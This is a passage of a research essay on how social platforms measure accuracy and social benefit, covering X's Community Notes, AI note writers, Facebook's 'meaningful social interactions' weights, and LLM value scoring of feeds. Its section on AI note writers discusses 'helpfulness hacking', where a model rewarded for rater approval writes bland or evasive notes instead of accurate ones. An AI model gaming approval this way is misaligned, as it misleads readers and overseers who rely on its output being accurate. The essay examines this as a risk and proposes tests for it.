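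Agreement between opponents is good evidence of accuracy only if raters judge independently. On X, volunteers earn the right to write notes by rating several notes the same way as the final verdict. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this rule, which X adopted in September 2022. The rule screens out careless or hostile raters, but it also gives newcomers who want to write notes a reason to guess what others will say instead of judging independently. If many people do this, agreement between opponents partly reflects their expectations of each other.

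A note can also be "helpful" without correcting a fact. Some contributors use notes to flag spam or credit the original creator of a copied post. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a similar mixture of notes on Meta's platforms during the American midterm elections.

### Notes that too few people rate

X shows few of the notes that volunteers write. Of the notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data that called a post misleading, 12% got the "helpful" status that puts a note on display, 3% were judged not helpful, and 85% never got a verdict. Laprevotte reports a 2024 finding by De, Bakker and others that X never shows a note on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note. Some proposed notes are wrong and some posts don't need one, so the 91% isn't an error rate. Still, readers can infer very little about a post's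 accuracy from the absence of a note.

Many of these notes have too few raters. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to be shown, and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 undecided notes that met every condition of the main model except the intercept. A third of them would have qualified if more people had rated them the same way. But 44% of those old enough to judge received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

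Laprevotte proposes comparing each note with notes that X has already published. The rule calculates four numbers for each side of the viewpoint scale: total support for the note, total opposition to it, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong viewpoints. A note qualifies if it does at least as well on all eight numbers as five published notes, and would still qualify after one more strongly hostile rating. It must also have a minimum level of support, and it fails if a rejected note did at least as well on every number. Because the rule uses totals, a favourable rating can never count against a note, as happened with note B.

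Laprevotte applied this rule to the records of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It would have published 105,019 of them, including 35,945 that X did not publish, while X published 91,670. Notes published under both rules would typically have appeared about an hour earlier under the new one. To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people who had been shown notes at random by X. They rated the added notes helpful 86% of the time, about the same rate as for notes that only X published, but lower than the 91% for all notes X published.

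The rule would also change how easily people could cheat. One established account could block 6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24% now, but five accounts working together could push through 18% of their targets, up from 4%. X would have to decide which kind of cheating is worse. The rule still requires support from both sides, so it helps overlooked notes much more than notes on which the two sides disagree.

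### True notes that one side rejects

Notes on divisive subjects do worse than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared election notes with all notes from the same period, from a month before each vote to a week after.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
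| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X showed 39% of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation, which hardly anyone defends. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the hidden election notes were accurate. Contributors might write worse notes during a campaign, when more of them want to make their opponents look bad. To show that the algorithm hides true notes, researchers would have to find plainly true notes and check whether X showed them.

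*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examines a rumour about the June 2026 primary. Posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. An automated news feed had loaded the totals for one group of candidates a minute before those for the group that included Pratt, and somebody had taken a screenshot in between. County records showed that Pratt had gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival, and the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false.

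DiResta found 29 posts that made the claim, with about 25 million views and 60 notes in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked it, and X showed none of them. Nearly all had enough ratings, but the raters were split. X also withheld the eight notes that defended the rumour, so no note spread it further. The case shows that even clear, public evidence may not bring opponents to agree. DiResta chose it because the system had failed, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

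Some notes divide people in ways that a left-right scale misses. Two conservatives may vote alike, for example, though one trusts public health agencies and the other doesn't. If both approve of a note about vaccines, they agree despite that difference, but the formula may put them at the same point and give the note no credit for their agreement. Andreou and Sirivianos tested for such a divide by giving each rater and note two factors instead of one and fitting the formula to 212.9 million ratings.

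In a separate test on more recent data, adding a second factor cut the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third made almost no difference. The second factor captured more than the topic of a note. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, and those positions still helped to predict how people rated notes on both subjects. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest along it. This is plausible, but they did not measure trust directly.

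Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of the fifth of these notes closest to the middle of the second scale, but only 11.7% of the fifth furthest from it. Adding a second factor to X's formula would not by itself get the notes furthest from the middle published, because their intercepts are low in both versions, and some may really be less helpful. X would also have to decide whether a note needs agreement between opponents on both scales, which would mean publishing even fewer notes, or on either one, which would mean publishing more.

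### Is wide acceptance the purpose?

Defenders of Community Notes can reply that the system is meant to produce notes that are widely accepted. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the programme at X, argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that trust in a note comes from who evaluates it. Large parts of the public distrust professional fact-checkers, and a true correction does little for readers who dismiss it as propaganda. Studies that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that users trusted notes more than experts' warnings. Notes also affect behaviour. In one study that Miller and colleagues cite, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

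This is a good defence of the notes that X shows, although some critics object that rewarding agreement is itself bad for democracy. It is a weaker argument for replacing fact-checkers. In *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) argue that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising subjects. When a post has no note, a reader can't tell whether nobody objected, too few people rated the notes, or opponents were deadlocked. The lack of a note can also do harm. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 study in which warnings on some false headlines made the false ones without warnings seem more accurate.

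DiResta, who supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking, thinks the system may show only whether people who disagree about a claim can agree on a note, not whether the claim is true. A platform can reasonably display a correction that both sides approve, but it has little reason to treat a post as accurate because a note failed to win that approval. A ranking system that used notes as its only sign of falsehood would make this mistake with the posts about Pratt.

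### What AI note writers changed

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes, though only people could rate them. Li and Bakker, two researchers at MIT, built an AI writer that searched the web and X, drafted a note if it found enough evidence, and checked the draft before submitting it. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from a three-month test.

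X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer than half as many ratings. Li and Bakker therefore compared the ratings themselves and found the AI notes at least as acceptable to each political group as the human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among those on the right. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 to 0.18.

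*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, covers all AI writers on X from September 2025 to March 2026. They wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, it was favorable for 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes. These figures don't compare notes on the same posts, so AI writers may have done better partly by choosing easier ones. Avoiding politics doesn't fully explain the difference, since X showed 15.8% of AI writers' political notes and 5.7% of those by people.

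AI writing then grew quickly. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, according to Miller and colleagues. At least one AI note appeared on 59% of the posts that had a visible note. By September, X was showing 86% more notes per day than a year earlier, counting both human and AI notes.

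*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reported in October that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. The system was designed to keep the company from deciding what is true, but it now relies on the company's software for most of its visible corrections. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but they can choose only from those that people or AI models have written.

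### Does an AI writer learn accuracy or acceptability?

X built the Community Writer to win approval. One model first estimates whether a post is likely to get a note that X will show. Two versions of Grok, one of which X has given extra training based on what people previously found helpful, then research the post and draft notes. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, another model deletes notes whose early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three.

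X also bases an AI writer's daily quota of notes on its success rate. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that reaches 20% may submit 500. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X showed 27% of notes about scams and 7% of notes about elections. A writer could therefore raise its success rate and earn a larger quota by avoiding elections, while still writing only accurate notes.

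A writer that X rewards for raters' approval will learn to be accurate to the extent that raters notice errors. Opponents have good reason to look for mistakes in a note they dislike, so the pressure to be accurate may be strong on contested subjects. It is weaker when neither side cares enough to open the links. If a note about a scam names the wrong company but sounds well sourced, both sides may approve of it. Li, De and colleagues warned of this problem in 2025, before X admitted any AI writers, and called it "helpfulness hacking". They also worried that models would settle on a bland style that offends nobody. When the truth is unwelcome, a writer might soften the point until it no longer corrects the post, or write about something else.

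In both R Street's data and Li and Bakker's, raters praise AI notes for neutral language and good sources. Accurate notes often have these qualities, but inaccurate ones can too. During the Los Angeles rumour, an AI tool on X drafted a note that confirmed the screenshot of Pratt's missing votes and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. The screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but the note supported a false claim. Raters did not approve the faulty version, and the tool later corrected it.

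Some evidence suggests that raters reward factual improvement. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of notes that an AI drafted and then revised in response to volunteers' suggestions. The AI was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and seldom adopted value judgements. Helpfulness scores rose most when a revision responded to a challenge to the note's main claim. But the analysis of what raised scores covered only 285 revisions, and nobody checked separately whether the revised notes were more accurate.

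All the comparisons between AI and human writers measure success by the ratings that the writers are trying to win, so they don't measure accuracy independently. Fact-checkers could do so by taking random samples of notes from before and after AI writers arrived and checking each note against the evidence, without seeing who wrote it or how people rated it. The samples would have to include notes that X didn't show. If the notes with high scores became less accurate over time, approval would be losing its value as a proxy for accuracy, as Goodhart's law predicts.

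Researchers could also test the raters by showing them pairs of notes identical except for one false detail. If the false versions scored nearly as well, a writer would have little to gain from getting such details right. To test how training on approval affects a model's handling of unwelcome truths, researchers could give it the same posts before and after that training, including posts like those about Pratt. If the model learned accuracy, it should make fewer errors without avoiding contested facts. If it mainly learned acceptability, it would write vaguer notes on those posts or decline to write any. X publishes the proposed notes and their ratings, so outsiders could begin the first test now, but only X can compare its model before and after training.

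## Can benefit to society be turned into a measurable target?

People can check a fact-check against election records or medical studies, but no such record shows whether a feed benefits society. This is partly because benefit to society includes the feed's effects on people who never open the app. For example, a recommender that makes an obscure village famous may please its users but burden the residents with crowds.

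The benefit can also take years to appear, and a feed is only one of many things that affect it. Stray and colleagues note that political polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that several countries with similar internet use show no rise. A fall in polarisation in the year after a platform changed its formula would not by itself show that the change had worked. A change that helps some people can also hurt others. Showing fewer dieting videos might protect users with eating disorders but frustrate those whose doctors have told them to lose weight, and someone has to decide how much each group's interests count.

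### What makes a measure valid?

Social scientists often measure things that they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that software developers should test for it too. One of its examples is a type of model that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. The models are supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but many of them predict future costs instead. Black patients often had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients who were equally ill. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were black, a surprisingly low share given how much worse black Americans' health is on average. A developer who checked only how accurately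 the model predicted costs would have missed the problem.

Jacobs and Wallach recommend asking whether a measure covers every important part of a concept, agrees with other good measures of it, picks up something else by mistake, and predicts what the concept ought to predict. They also recommend asking what happens when people start to use the measure. The answers are a matter of degree, so a measure can be valid enough for one purpose and not for another. When people disagree about what a concept means, as they do about fairness, designers should at least state which meaning they are measuring.

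### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook after the change. Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the system would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed.

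Facebook also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The team had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how much more people would post in response. The scale for the first half of 2018 included these values:

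| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook gave a comment 30 points if it was "significant", meaning that it contained at least five different words or symbols. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. An insult of five different words from a stranger would therefore earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, the same as nine one-point likes from friends if friends' likes counted in full.

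How well this scale measured meaning depends on what people mean by the word. For *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan about a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or practical effect that people believed had improved their own life, the other person's life or the relationship. Interactions with friends and family were more likely to be meaningful, as were shared activities.

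Facebook's scale used multipliers to account for closeness, and the company's survey supported this, since people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. But the scale did not measure whether an exchange had improved anyone's life. Many people in the survey placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned the maximum 30 points. The experiments with extra likes and comments showed what made people post more, which Facebook wanted for business reasons, but not whether people found the interactions meaningful.

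Even the measure of closeness was doubtful. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had changed what it meant to add a friend. The feed rarely showed people posts by friends who didn't share their interests. Adding more of these friends therefore had almost no downside, and a Facebook friendship had become weaker evidence that two people cared about each other.

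### What happened after the change

Facebook got some of the results it had hoped for. Hagey and Horwitz report that users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

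Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals were doing poorly, while "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

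These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a negative campaign has reason to blame Facebook for it. Statistics from outside the company are also hard to interpret. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could explain much of the rise. Facebook's own research is better evidence. An internal memo from November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended to other popular publishers. Company researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The points evidently measured conflict as well as connection, and they did not match users' own judgements of their feeds.

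In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed one part of its ranking formula for posts about politics and health. It had ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it after a long chain of reshares, and tests had shown that reducing its weight limited the spread of false content. Staff wanted to remove it more widely. According to an internal memo about their meeting with Zuckerberg, he was open to a test, but "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for meaningful contact, and now a proposal to repair the feed had to avoid lowering it. This is close to what Nguyen calls value capture.

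Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace a similar history for the angry-face emoji in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, published in *The Washington Post*. An angry reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. In 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts, but the company rejected a proposal to treat emotions differently. Some staff pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. An emoji's meaning can also vary by country. According to an internal note cited by Metz, people in Myanmar find a "haha" reaction to a serious post insulting.

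Facebook finally cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Facebook could make this improvement without a complete definition of a meaningful interaction because it had good evidence that one term in the formula was doing harm.

Company spokesman Andy Stone said in response to the *Journal*'s report that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is a fair point about polarisation in general, but the internal researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded outrage. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. In August 2021 the company announced that it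 was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### Setting a target for diversity in the news

A news app can set a target for what it shows users, rather than infer a social benefit from what they do, as Facebook did. Stray and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its news app to show readers several political outlooks. The company first investigates whether greater diversity could backfire. It then trains a model to predict whether raters would judge that a set of articles contains "productive" disagreement, and adds the predictions to its ranking. If tests on a small group of readers go well, it launches the change and limits how far other teams' later changes may reduce diversity.

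*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) gives simple exposure to opposing views as an example of a measure with poor validity. Judging whether the disagreement is productive should improve the measure, though it would still describe the articles and not their readers.

Diversity also serves different purposes. Stray and colleagues mention tolerance and challenging the status quo, among others. An editor who wants to promote tolerance might choose fair statements of the main parties' views, while one who wants to challenge the status quo might look for people all the main parties ignore. Both feeds would be diverse, but no single diversity score could measure both well.

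Once editors have chosen a target, software can move recommendations towards it. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, NAILS, that does this without retraining the recommender. For each category of news, NAILS divides the share that editors want by the share the recommender currently gives. It multiplies the predicted probability that a reader will choose an article by the ratio for that article's category, then rescales each reader's probabilities to add up to 1.

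Suppose that crime currently gets 40% and politics 10%, and that the editors want 20% for each. NAILS multiplies the probabilities for crime articles by 0.5 and those for political articles by 2:

| Reader | Crime article | Political article | Ranked first after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader | 6% × 0.5 = 3% | 2% × 2 = 4% | Politics |
| Keen crime reader | 10% × 0.5 = 5% | 1% × 2 = 2% | Crime |

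Rescaling changes these percentages but not their order, so the method shifts the overall mix while still allowing for individual tastes. Editors can reduce the effect by blending the new probabilities with the old ones.

Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS with two targets on records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. One target was the mix of categories among the articles that editors had made available to the recommender, and the other gave every category an equal share. They compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older method that builds each reader's list one article at a time to fit the target. The table gives the average mismatch between the target and a reader's top ten articles, where 0 is a perfect match. The NAILS figures are for the version that always picks the articles with the highest probabilities.

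| Target | No adjustment | NAILS at its best | CaliRec at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' mix | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares | 4.87 | 3.16 | 0.03 |

A second version of NAILS, which draws articles at random according to their probabilities, reached 2.03 for the editors' mix and 2.51 for equal shares, but random drawing without any adjustment already gave 2.06 and 3.89. CaliRec met the equal-shares target almost exactly. NAILS does not guarantee an exact match, and it succeeds mostly in the total across all readers, which is what it was designed to adjust. The difference between that total and what each reader sees would matter a great deal for political diversity. A newspaper could meet a target of half left-wing and half right-wing articles by showing half of its readers only left-wing articles and the other half only right-wing ones.

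Neither method can determine which target is right. Equal shares would give music as much space as news. The editors' mix sounds more sensible, but Kruse and colleagues inferred it from the articles on offer, and a newspaper may publish many crime stories because they are cheap to produce. The choice would be even harder for political views, which this test did not cover. Equal space would give a tiny party as much as the governing one, while space in proportion to votes would favour the parties that won the last election.

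The test does give editors some idea of how changing the mix affects the system's predictions. Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved predictions of what readers had clicked on, while moving towards equal shares generally made them worse. Kruse and colleagues used past records, so they could not measure how a new mix would affect readers or whether it would make them better citizens.

### Measuring well-being and asking users

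Governments have measured social benefit for much longer than platforms have. They once relied mainly on figures such as employment and crime, but many now also ask people how much they agree with statements like "The conditions of my life are excellent". A well-being index can combine these answers with data on health, relationships and income. It comes closer than clicks to measuring what people ultimately care about, though somebody has to decide how much each part counts.

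It is hard to connect an index to a particular feed, let alone a particular post. Stray and colleagues cite a study in which social media use was associated with a fall in self-reported mental health of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, an experimenter would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups. If changing one weight in a formula had a tenth of that effect, each group would need about 630,000 people, who would have to be followed for long enough for the effect to appear. A large platform could do this occasionally, for a major change, but not for every adjustment its engineers make.

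Surveys about the feed itself are quicker. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time. The answers can distinguish videos people were glad to have seen from ones they merely watched. But people may give answers that make them look good, different age groups may use the same scale differently, and small changes in wording can alter the results. Users also can't report effects they don't know about, such as how their own posts affect other people.

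Researchers often measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", which asks people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and then take the difference between the two ratings. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a proposal to ask these questions on social media and link the answers to what users have recently seen, so that a platform could learn which posts tend to reduce the gap. Someone who rates their own party at 80 and the other at 20 has a gap of 60. If they lower their own party's rating to 50, the gap halves, although they like their opponents no better than before. A platform that measured only the gap would count this as progress, so it should track both ratings separately.

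In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), Said, Pera and Ekstrand warn against looking for one best measure of any kind. They ask researchers to state a system's social goals and connect their technical work to those goals. Several measures with different weaknesses are harder to misread than one. If a change raises the number of comments while users report that their feeds have got worse, as happened at Facebook in 2018, the company has a reason to investigate.

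### Could a measure of democratic health harm democracy?

Some critics think the search for better measures is itself a mistake. *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) responds to an early proposal by Ovadya to rank feeds by how well posts bridge social divisions. Clyde doubts that any "closed metric", a fixed quantity that defines success in advance, can support democracy. Democratic citizens argue about what counts as success, and their rights do not depend on whether respecting those rights raises a score.

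Clyde compares bridging with citizens' assemblies, in which a varied group of people spends several days discussing an issue with the help of experts and a moderator. Participants often become less polarised, but Clyde values assemblies because people leave with opinions they have thought through and can stand behind, whether or not they agree. An algorithm that promotes agreeable posts might also reduce polarisation, but without leading people to think through their opinions.

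Clyde also worries that people such as climate campaigners might have to soften alarming news to reach an audience, even if the alarm is justified. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) similarly warns that bridging may conflict with dissent and protest, and could favour bland posts with broad appeal. People could also game a system that rewarded curiosity and compassion by posting sarcastic questions, or by staging a cruel remark and a kind reply.

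Bridging scores can endanger minorities because they reward posts that both main sides approve of. Suppose 49% of users are on the left, 49% on the right, and 2% belong to a small religious group. If a member of the group posts a complaint about police harassment and most other users are indifferent, the post gets little approval from either main side and ranks low. A joke mocking the group could please both sides and rank high. Adding the group to the model as a third side whose approval also counts would help, but designers could do this only if they knew the division existed.

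Ovadya and Thorburn accept part of this criticism. They write that no single humanly understandable formula is likely to capture mutual understanding and trust, and they list how to tell where bridging is appropriate as an open question. They also acknowledge that puppy videos could win approval from every side without improving political debate. But they reject the idea that bridging means bringing everyone to the centre, because they want people to keep disagreeing while understanding each other better.

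Their main reply is that every system that directs attention already rewards or punishes bridging to some extent. *The Supreme Court Should Handle Cases Concerning Algorithms Based on Technical Specificity* (Massachi, 2023) makes the same point about ranking in general, arguing that a system promotes whatever helps its objective, good or bad. Facebook's points for comments and reshares had already given the Polish party a reason to change what it said to voters, without any bridging score. If a platform declines to measure its effect on public debate, the effect continues and the existing objective stays in place.

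This reply refutes the view that leaving social aims out of the formula is neutral, but it doesn't show that a bridging score would be better than the objective it replaced. Clyde, who also thinks current recommenders are bad for democracy, could accept the reply and still oppose the score. Much of Clyde's worry is about over-optimisation, which a platform can reduce by using a measure to check its ranking instead of maximising that measure. For example, it could test whether a new formula makes political posts more hostile and, separately, whether posts by small groups reach fewer people. It could then hold back the launch if either result is bad. Somebody would still have to choose the groups and decide how large a loss is acceptable, but authors would gain much less by tailoring their posts to a measure that isn't part of the ranking score.

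## Can language models recognise values that rules cannot state?

Software used to need explicit rules or thousands of labelled examples to tell a kind comment from a cruel one. A language model may need only a description of the concept in ordinary words, so a platform could try to score posts for a value directly instead of inferring it from clicks and replies.

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for doing this. Social scientists have spent decades defining and measuring concepts such as "prodemocratic", which the paper admits can seem slippery. Their codebooks give instructions detailed enough for people working separately to label the same material in the same way. Bernstein and colleagues argue that many of these codebooks are now precise enough to give to an AI model, and they imagine a large library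 of tested models that any platform could use. On this view, a concept such as democracy is definite enough to work with if trained people can apply its codebook and agree, even if nobody has a complete theory of it.

### From a survey scale to a ranked feed

Several of the same researchers had already tried the idea. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) defines a "societal objective function" as a ranking objective built from an established social science measure. The researchers chose a scale of anti-democratic attitudes that political scientists had used in a study of about 32,000 Americans. It has eight variables: animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for violence against opponents, support for candidates who break democratic rules, resistance to cooperation between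 the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters, and biased judgement of politicised facts.

The scale measures people's attitudes through questions such as whether their party should reject the result of an election it loses. Jia and colleagues rewrote it to rate how far a post would promote each of the eight attitudes in its audience, from 1 (no sign of it) to 3 (a strong sign). Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts and added up the eight ratings, which gave each post a total between 8 and 24. Their agreement was 0.895, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then turned the rewritten scale into eight prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. To rank a feed, they put the posts with the highest totals at the bottom.

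The prompts still contain plenty of rules. The one for partisan violence defines the concept, gives examples such as threatening messages, and asks whether the post supports partisan violence, whether it calls the other side names, and whether it uses emotion or exaggeration. It then says how to combine the answers:

| What the post contains | Rating |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 1 |
| Name-calling, emotion or both, but no support for violence | 2 |
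| All three | 3 |
| Support for violence, but not both of the others | No rule |

A post that calmly recommends violence falls into the last row, so GPT-4 had to pick a rating without a rule. McDowell would expect gaps like this in any code. Ordinary software would need a programmer to fill the gap, but a language model can use the definition and the examples to make a reasonable guess.

### What the first experiments found

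Jia and colleagues first tested the idea with their own ratings. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to seven groups. Six groups read 60 posts on an imitation social network, with a different arrangement for each group, and the seventh saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer. The table compares each group's animosity with that of the group whose feed put the posts with the most likes, comments and shares first.

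| Feed | Difference in animosity (points) |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 (may be chance) |
| Left and right balanced | −1.0 (may be chance) |

Moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom reduced animosity by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and readers were no less satisfied with the feed. But sorting by time did equally well, so the experiment is better evidence against ranking political posts by engagement than for ranking them by this scale. None of the feeds changed readers' support for undemocratic practices, which is one of the scale's variables.

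The researchers next compared GPT-4's ratings with their own on 200 posts that they had not used to write the prompts. The total scores matched well, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but agreement on the separate variables varied widely. It was 0.81 for partisan animosity and 0.73 for partisan violence, but −0.09 for undemocratic practices, slightly worse than chance. The rarity of such practices in the posts may partly explain the low figure, as with the climate labels, but GPT-4's ratings for this variable also differed from the researchers' on more than a quarter of the posts.

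The totals could still match because the prompts for all three variables ask about name-calling and emotion. Suppose one post insults the other party but supports neither violence nor undemocratic practices. It gets 3 for animosity and 2 for each of the others, a total of 7. Another post calmly urges governors to ignore court rulings by judges from the other party. It gets 1 for animosity, 1 for violence and at most 3 for undemocratic practices, a total of at most 5. On these variables, the feed would rank the insulting post below the calm one because the score partly measures tone.

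That may not matter if the aim is to reduce animosity, since insults plausibly cause it. When Jia and colleagues repeated the feed experiment on 558 people using GPT-4's ratings instead of their own, animosity again fell by a quarter of a standard deviation. GPT-4 was a good enough substitute for the two researchers for this purpose, even though it could not reliably reproduce their judgement of what counts as undemocratic.

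### Letting users set the weights

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* applies a similar method to all 19 of Schwartz's basic values. The researchers gave GPT-4o definitions of the values and two hand-labelled posts. The model rated how strongly each new post reflected each value, from 0 to 6. Users give each value a weight from −1 (see less) to 1 (see more), and a post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings.

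In one of the posts, an Amazon vice-president credits "a series of managers" who fought for the writer's promotion, and offers to explain how others can do the same. GPT-4o gave it 6 for achievement, 3 for dominance and 2 for humility, along with ratings for five other values. A post praising Tesla's team for a new computing cluster got 5 for achievement and 0 for the other two. Here is how the posts would score for two imaginary users who leave all their other weights at zero:

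| User's weights | Amazon post | Tesla post |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement 1, dominance −0.5, humility 0.5 | 6 − 1.5 + 1 = 5.5 | 5 |
| Achievement 0.5, dominance −1, humility 1 | 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 | 2.5 |

The first user would see the Amazon post first, and the second would see the Tesla post first. The order for the second user depends on a debatable label. Thanking your managers is humble, but announcing that you became a vice-president is less so, and a humility rating of 3 would have put the Amazon post ahead. The scale also gives 0 both to posts that don't mention a value and to posts that oppose it, so someone who gives tradition the full weight of 1 can't push a post mocking religious customs below a post reporting a football score.

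To find out whether users noticed the difference, the researchers showed 141 people two unlabelled versions of their own X feed. One was in X's order and the other was ranked by a value the person held strongly. People correctly identified which version contained more of that value 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The figure was 90% for caring but only 47% for "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting others). In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time if they had changed one slider and 62% if they had changed more.

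These results show that the labels correspond to something users can see, although the effect becomes hard to spot when several values are combined. They don't show that the weights express what users value. In a smaller study, 13 people talked through their choices as they moved the sliders. One raised the weight on achievement to get more posts about AI, and also got posts about a motivational speaker. Another cared about nature but lowered its weight because on Twitter people would "amplify the worst part of it".

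### How well do the labels match human judgement?

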